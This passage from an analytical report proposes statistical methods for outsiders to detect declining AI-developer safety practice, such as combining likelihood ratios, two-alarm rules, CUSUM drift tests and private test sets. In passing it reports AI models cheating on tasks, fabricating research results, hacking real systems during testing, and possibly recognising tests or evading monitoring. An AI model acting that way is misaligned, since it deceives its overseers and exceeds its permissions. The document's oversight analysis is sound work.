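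OpenAI had disclosed the behaviour in its system card, which acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", according to R&D World. METR saw this openness, along with OpenAI's monitoring of internal use and its willingness to share incidents, as "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment". METR reasoned that a company able to detect and report small misbehaviour would probably notice more serious misbehaviour.

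One day later, OpenAI's monitoring detected something worse, and staff decided to let the test continue. METR's inference about detection was partly right, but detection protects people only if someone acts on it. METR had credited OpenAI with monitoring models in internal use, and a reader could easily have assumed that OpenAI also monitored models in training. At Texas City, BP likewise counted leaks but didn't use the count to manage the refinery.

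METR also disclosed limits to its evaluation. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, although METR said their review had not changed its conclusions. METR also said that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether models were learning to evade monitoring.

Another public signal came in June, when a METR progress report (2026) found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. OpenAI's later investigation fits this finding. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. METR's finding was not specific to OpenAI, so it was a reason to ask every developer how it contained its agents.

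Several signals that now seem relevant came too late to serve as warnings. The disputed change to OpenAI's preparedness team, the three dismissals and David Robinson's resignation all followed the intrusion. The public also learned of the employees' reported warning about monitoring only after the intrusion.

### Hindsight

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who learn how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That is a fair criticism of people who had the alerts. Outsiders had much less information, so it would be unfair to say they should have predicted the break-in.

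After July, the record cheating rate is easy to read as an obvious warning. METR had also written that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Both worries are reasonable, but an observer who treats a rise and a fall as equally bad news can't learn anything from the rate. They have to decide beforehand what other evidence, such as a private test or a check on the monitoring, would distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour.

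Other developers' records also make OpenAI's look less distinctive. Axios reported that, in the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Three of the four highest-ranked companies in the July index have therefore disclosed such incidents. A signal that pointed only to OpenAI in June would have missed the other two. The lower-ranked companies may have had no such incidents, or may not have looked for them.

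A fairer test would be to collect what was public about several developers on 30 June, remove their names, and ask people who don't know the outcomes which developer most needed closer inspection. If they chose OpenAI no more often than the others, the earlier signals were weaker than they now seem. Hiding the developers' identities would be hard, because anyone who follows AI closely would recognise them.

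The case is also a better test of detecting poor safety practice than of detecting a decline in it, because OpenAI may never have monitored its training runs.

### Which signals earned trust

| Case | Signal that reassured people | Signal that pointed to the problem | Could outsiders see the second signal in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | Injury rate | Leaks and unfinished safety work | Mostly not |
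| Volkswagen | Laboratory test | Road test | Yes, once someone paid for it |
| Foreign ships | Certificates | Detentions in port | Yes |
| Autocracies' growth | Official figures | Light at night | Only as an average, years later |
| OpenAI | Ranking for risk assessment | Watchdog's complaint; cheating rate | Yes, but both were ambiguous |

Direct measurements by outsiders did best, especially those made in realistic conditions, such as the road tests and port inspections. For AI, this supports relying on private tests of released models and testing a competitor's model the same way for comparison. It also supports giving independent evaluators access to unreleased models, because tests of released ones could not have revealed that OpenAI's training runs were unmonitored.

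Counts of small failures were more useful than the absence of disasters. Texas City had hundreds of leaks a year but few explosions, so leak counts could show a trend long before the next explosion. AI developers could publish similar figures, such as how often agents in testing exceed their permissions. They should also publish how many alerts led someone to stop a test and how long the decision took, since people at both BP and OpenAI received warnings and did not do enough about them. An alert count could rise because monitoring had improved, so readers would need to treat it as cautiously as a count of whistleblower reports.

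Overall grades and official certificates did worst. They were often accurate about what they measured, but people took them as evidence of something else. For example, the injury rate had in fact improved, and OpenAI may have had the broadest risk assessment.

Five cases are too few to say how reliable any kind of signal is. Even a signal that is right only 47% of the time has a 5% chance of being right in four independent cases out of four. The cases are also not a random sample. Texas City, Volkswagen and OpenAI are included because something went badly wrong, whereas a refinery where leaks rose for two years without an accident would not have an investigation report to draw on.

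Such cases can show which signals moved when practice was bad, but not how often the same signals move when practice is sound. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both. Port inspections come closest to providing both, because inspectors also record the ships they find in good order. An observer of AI developers could build a similar record by writing down every warning when it appears, checking a year later whether it was correct, and keeping the false alarms in the record.

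## Combining the signals and deciding when to raise an alarm

No single outside signal can establish whether a developer's safety practice has declined, so an observer has to combine several. The table rates six kinds of signal. "Cost of faking" is how hard it would be for a developer with poor practice to look sound.

| Indicator | Directness | Delay | Coverage in opaque jurisdictions | Cost of faking | Main confounder |
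|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tests of released models | High: they measure the safeguards | Short: days or weeks after release | Good for open weights, none for internal models | High: a developer can't train on questions it hasn't seen | The model may recognise the test |
| Jailbreaks and incidents in public use | Low: they also depend on users and attackers | Medium: reports take time to appear | Patchy: databases favour English | Medium: blocking published prompts is easy | Number of users |
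| Safety policies and system cards | Low: they describe promises and selected results | Short: visible on publication | Poor: many developers publish no policy | Low: it takes only writing | New laws, or honest learning |
| Staffing and departures | Medium: they show effort, not results | Medium: profiles and papers lag by months | Fair: adverts and papers, few public resignations | Medium: retitling is cheap, hiring is not | Ordinary turnover |
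| Employee reports | High: insiders see the work | Unpredictable: often after an accident | Poor: little legal protection | Low: frightened staff stay silent | Willingness to speak |
| Insurance terms and investor statements | Low: they follow liability and financial risk | Long: most renewals and reports are yearly | Poor: few policies are public, few developers listed | Medium: false answers risk lawsuits or lost cover | Market conditions and the law |

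These ratings are judgements, and even the best indicator has a serious weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes, and outsiders can't rule this out if the developer can't.

The insurance rating could improve if the US government made insurers price the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter (2026) proposes this in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. A separate price for each developer would help an observer much more than one price for the industry.

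Some signals attract much attention but have a likelihood ratio close to 1. For example, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon said in a viral post that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*. Another example is the warning in Anthropic's amended share prospectus that the company might imminently meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, called this line "highly scary".

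### Multiplying the odds

Suppose an observer starts with a 20% probability that a developer's practice has eroded, then learns three things. The developer's new model refuses fewer harmful requests in a private test, the company has weakened its safety policy without announcing it, and an unusual number of safety staff have left. For illustration, give the test result a likelihood ratio of 4 and the other two signals 1.5 each. If all three are independent,

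$$0.25 \times 4 \times 1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25, \qquad \frac{2.25}{1 + 2.25} \approx 69\% .$$

The test matters most because it alone would raise the probability to 50%, while the other two signals together would raise it only to 36%.

The policy change and the departures may share a cause. A new chief executive might rewrite the policy and also drive people away, whether or not anyone cuts back on testing. Suppose that, among developers that weaken a policy this way, 68% of the eroded ones and 60% of the sound ones lose an unusual number of staff. Once the observer knows about the policy, the departures have a ratio of only 68/60, or about 1.13. The combined ratio for the two signals is then 1.7 instead of 2.25, and the probability of erosion is 63%.

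Signals can also overlap because observers share evidence. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers do the scoring. Low marks for a framework from both organisations are therefore closer to one signal than two.

The base rate affects the answer much more than the overlap does.

| Base rate | All three signals independent | Last two share a cause |
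|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 12% |
| 5% | 32% | 26% |
| 10% | 50% | 43% |
| 20% | 69% | 63% |
| 40% | 86% | 82% |

Nobody knows the true base rate. Of the seven developers with scores in the last three editions of the AI Safety Index, only xAI ended clearly below its earlier range, which suggests a base rate of roughly 14%. But the index measures more than safety practice, and seven developers is a very small sample. Someone who considers any base rate from 5% to 40% reasonable should report a probability between 26% and 82%, which is a good reason to investigate but a poor basis for an accusation.

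The observer also has to count the signals that did not change. Suppose the other three kinds of indicator did not change, and each has a ratio of 0.8 because no change is slightly more likely at a sound developer. Including them lowers the probability from 63% to 47%. An observer who counts only the signals that changed for the worse will overestimate erosion.

### How many alarms will be false

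An observer who checks nine developers on six indicators every quarter makes 216 checks a year. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 11 false alarms a year even if no developer has changed anything.

One remedy is to act only when two indicators give an alarm for the same developer in the same quarter. If the indicators are independent, the chance of this happening by luck is

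$$1 - 0.95^6 - 6 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^5 \approx 3.3\% .$$

Nine developers over four quarters give 36 chances, so the observer should expect about one false alarm a year.

Requiring at least two of the six indicators to detect erosion before raising an alarm means missing more cases. If each indicator has a 40% chance of detecting erosion in a given quarter, at least one will detect it 95% of the time, but two or more will do so only 77% of the time. If each has a 20% chance, requiring two raises the share of cases missed in a quarter from 26% to 66%.

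The remaining alarms are much more likely to be correct. With the stronger indicators and a base rate of 20%, safety practice would have eroded at only 47% of the developers flagged under the looser rule, compared with 85% of those flagged under the stricter one.

Requiring two alarms at the same time gives less protection against false alarms when indicators move together. If two of the six always gave false alarms at the same time, perhaps because both react to reorganisations, that pair alone would cause almost two false alarms a year. Delays are another problem, since a policy change is visible at once but a drop in research papers may take months to appear. The observer could allow for this by looking for two alarms within the same half-year, but that would produce about two false alarms a year.

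The two-alarm rule also favours secretive developers. If outsiders can follow only two of a developer's six indicators, both must give an alarm, and the chance of detecting erosion in a given quarter falls from 77% to 16%. The observer can compensate by accepting a higher false-alarm rate for each indicator. At 18% each, the chance that both give a false alarm is still 3.3%, and the chance of detection rises to about 47% if the readings follow a bell curve.

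### Detecting slow drift

Safety practice can decline in steps that are each too small to trigger an alarm. A *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls over time. To detect a fall, the observer calculates

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + (\mu_0 - x_i) - k),$$

where $x_i$ is the latest reading, $\mu_0$ the baseline and $k$ an allowance for ordinary fluctuation. The total never drops below zero, so good results from years ago can't offset a decline now. The observer raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Common settings are half a standard deviation for $k$ and four standard deviations for $h$, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024).

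Suppose a hosted model has long refused 90% of harmful requests. Each month a tester sends it 200 new ones from a private pool, so the measured refusal rate varies by about two percentage points by chance. In this case, $k$ is 1 point and $h$ is 8 points.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused (%) | 91 | 89 | 90 | 88 | 87 | 88 | 86 | 88 | 87 |
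| Shortfall minus allowance | −2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Running total $S$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

No reading is more than four points below the baseline, so a six-point threshold would never trigger an alarm. The running total passes 8 in the ninth month.

Statisticians compare such tests by their *average run length*, the average number of readings before an alarm. Under an approximation used in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024), this test would give a false alarm about once in 340 months and detect a lasting two-point fall after about eight months. A threshold for single readings with the same false-alarm rate would take about 25 months to detect the same fall. In *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025), a cumulative test on real records of escalator faults and repairs detected a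 change by the 16th observation, while a chart that judged each observation separately never detected it.

The test needs frequent readings. An index that appears twice a year would take four years to supply eight readings, and the developer might have replaced its models many times by then. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) warns that the stated false-alarm rate can also be badly wrong if the data do not follow a bell curve. Refusal rates close to 100% and departures from small teams usually do not follow one. The paper's remedy is to set the limits by resampling past data, which requires a reasonably long record.

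The baseline also has to stay fixed, because the shortfalls never accumulate if the observer resets it after every release.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* could supply some of the data. It publishes results from testing 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An observer looking for drift would compare each model with the same developer's earlier ones, after checking that the attacks had not changed.

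### One index or several separate signals

Combining the indicators into one index gives ministers and journalists a single number they can understand, and fixed weights stop the observer from emphasising whichever indicator looks worst. Averaging also reduces noise. If six indicators measure the same thing, each with an independent error of six points, their average has an error of about 2.4 points.

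Averaging the indicators into a single index can hide a serious decline, because they usually measure different things. If a developer's safeguards score falls by 30 points while its other five scores rise by six points each, the index does not change.

English hospitals provide a good test of a single index. Their regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), combined about 150 equally weighted indicators into one risk score for each hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. *Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections. The score separated trusts performing well from those performing poorly only 47.6% of the time.

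Inspectors found poor performance at 78% of the "high risk" trusts and 81% of the "low risk" ones. A high score therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which makes it useless as a warning. The top risk band was somewhat better at finding the 13 worst trusts, with a ratio of about 2, but it included only 6 of them.

Griffiths and colleagues could not tell why the score failed. Equal weighting may have buried a few good indicators among many poor ones, or the inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable. *Accounting for failure* adds that hospital data often arrived months late, and that figures for a whole trust could hide problems in one part of it. A company-wide safety score could hide a badly tested model in the same way.

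Imperial College London uses a panel of separate signals instead. Its system runs a cumulative-sum test on deaths for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures at every acute trust in England. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, one of the system's early alerts was critical in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care.

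*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined 154 alerts that the CQC had pursued. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of these cases, and in 25% they thought failings might have affected patients.

Those results probably make the panel look better than it is. Staff who know about an alert search harder for problems, and nobody reviewed hospitals without alerts for comparison. The CQC's inspectors found poor performance at about 80% of trusts, so finding something to improve after 69% of alerts is weak evidence for the panel. The system is also set to allow only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, so it misses some bad care. Most of the researchers worked at Imperial, though two came from other institutions.

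An alert about deaths from septicaemia shows a hospital where to look, which a high overall risk score cannot do. The same applies to AI. Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An average of the two would have shown only modest progress. An observer should therefore use separate signals to raise alarms and use an index, if at all, only to summarise them.

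### Making the signals harder to game

Private test questions are the most obvious defence, and both UK AISI and Gray Swan use them. But testing a hosted model sends the questions to the developer's servers, so they may not stay private for long.

Replacing some of the test requests each time limits the damage from leaks and helps reveal them. Suppose a tester keeps 150 old requests and adds 50 new ones of similar difficulty. If the model refuses 95% of the old requests but only 80% of the new ones, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The developer has probably seen the old requests, so the score on the new ones is the better measure of the model's safeguards.

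An observer can also rotate whole indicators, choosing at random which ones to examine closely each quarter, so that a developer can't concentrate on the few it expects someone to check. But each indicator then gets fewer readings, which slows down a cumulative-sum test. Griffiths and colleagues suggest inspecting hospitals at random as an alternative to targeting them with an unreliable score.

Secrecy can be unfair to developers, because even careful testers make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors. A tester can do both by showing the developer the failed answers and the settings, then retiring those questions.

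It also helps to use sources with different interests. Developers benefit from looking safe, and security companies from finding flaws. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Its low grades may still be right, but a finding is more persuasive when it goes against the finder's interest, as when a developer reports its own failed test. A developer would also find it harder to mislead its insurer, outside testers and former staff all at once than any one of them.

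### Matching the response to the evidence

The right level of certainty depends on what the observer plans to do. Let $H$ be the harm of taking a step against a sound developer, and $M$ the harm of not yet taking it against one whose practice has eroded. The step is worth taking if the probability of erosion exceeds

$$\frac{H}{H + M} .$$

The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Step | What it involves | $H$ compared with $M$ | Minimum probability |
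|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Check the data and take readings more often | One-third | 25% |
| Ask the developer | Send the evidence privately and request an explanation | Half | 33% |
| Test again | Have a different tester use new questions | Equal | 50% |
| Publish | Release the evidence with the developer's reply | Three times | 75% |
| Restrict market access | A government or large customer limits sales or purchases | Nine times | 90% |

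The 63% probability for the developer in the earlier example would justify another test but not publication. If a different tester also found a fall, with a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability would rise to 87%, enough to publish. If that tester found no fall, with a ratio of 0.3, it would drop to 34%, and the observer could go back to asking questions. The second tester needs a different method and different questions, because otherwise a flaw in the first set-up could produce the same error twice.

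Hospitals had a similar problem with repeated alerts. They reported deficient care in 75% of cases with a single alert, but in only 52% of cases with several alerts for the same condition within a year. The second group had only 27 cases, so the difference is uncertain, but an innocent cause that persists, such as unusually sick patients, will keep setting off the same alarm.

*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of maternity care, stresses that a signal does not necessarily mean performance has deteriorated, and that every investigation should begin by checking the data for accuracy. For an AI model, that means confirming the version, the settings and whether the developer's filters were on.

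Imperial's alert letters are a good model for the next step. Each one gives the hospital's chief executive the chart, the expected and actual deaths, and the probability that the alert arose by chance. It also lists possible innocent explanations, including coding errors and an unusual mix of patients. A letter to an AI developer could do the same, listing explanations such as a new legal duty or a changed filter.

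It should also set a short deadline. The hospital letters went out a median of 15 weeks after deaths crossed the threshold, and the CQC typically took another 23 weeks to close a case. An AI developer could release several models in that time.

If a developer responds with a plan to improve, the observer should keep the case open and check later whether the developer carried it out. The CQC's investigations produced action plans for 77% of the alerts it pursued, including more than half of those where hospitals had not identified any problem with care, but Cecil and colleagues did not establish whether the hospitals carried out the plans.

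Only governments and customers can restrict market access, and they may do so for reasons other than declining safety practice. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. The Institute describes the order as a response to what such models could do, so it should not count as evidence that Anthropic's safety practice had declined. Governments could take the milder step of requiring an independent audit before they buy a model, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

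The 90% threshold for restrictions should fall if the possible harm is extreme. If the suspected lapse would let a model help someone make a biological weapon, $M$ might equal $H$, and a government could reasonably impose a temporary restriction at 50% while it ran more tests.

### The cost of a false accusation

An observer who published every alarm under the looser rule would wrongly accuse each of the nine developers more than once a year on average. The developers would lose customers and staff, and the public would soon stop listening.

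False accusations also discourage openness. If a company publishes a candid system card and critics misread it as evidence of decline, its lawyers will want the next card to contain less. Other companies will notice. Observers would then have less evidence about every developer, and the most open companies would have been harmed the most.

Accusations across borders carry further risks. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in May 2026, and by late October Concordia AI was analysing new Chinese export controls on AI. American officials have accused leading Chinese developers of military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. In this setting, Chinese officials could easily see a mistaken American claim about a Chinese model's safeguards as an attempt to protect American companies. If a developer responded by no longer publishing its weights, outsiders would lose their best evidence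 about its safeguards.

Testing American, Chinese and European models in the same way, and publishing all the results together, would make such suspicions less plausible. A tester from a third country could repeat the tests that gave the most contentious results. Careful wording also helps. A developer can check and dispute a claim such as "this model's refusal rate is 12 points lower than its predecessor's", but would find it much harder to answer "this company has abandoned safety".

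Staying silent can also do serious harm, as the failings at Stafford Hospital showed. Fear of making a false accusation is a reason to delay publication, but the observer should still ask the developer about the alarm privately, which burdens a sound developer very little. Even an observer who publishes only when the probability of a decline is above 75% should expect some published alarms to be wrong, perhaps as many as a quarter. They should state the probability each time and correct a mistaken alarm as prominently as they announced it.
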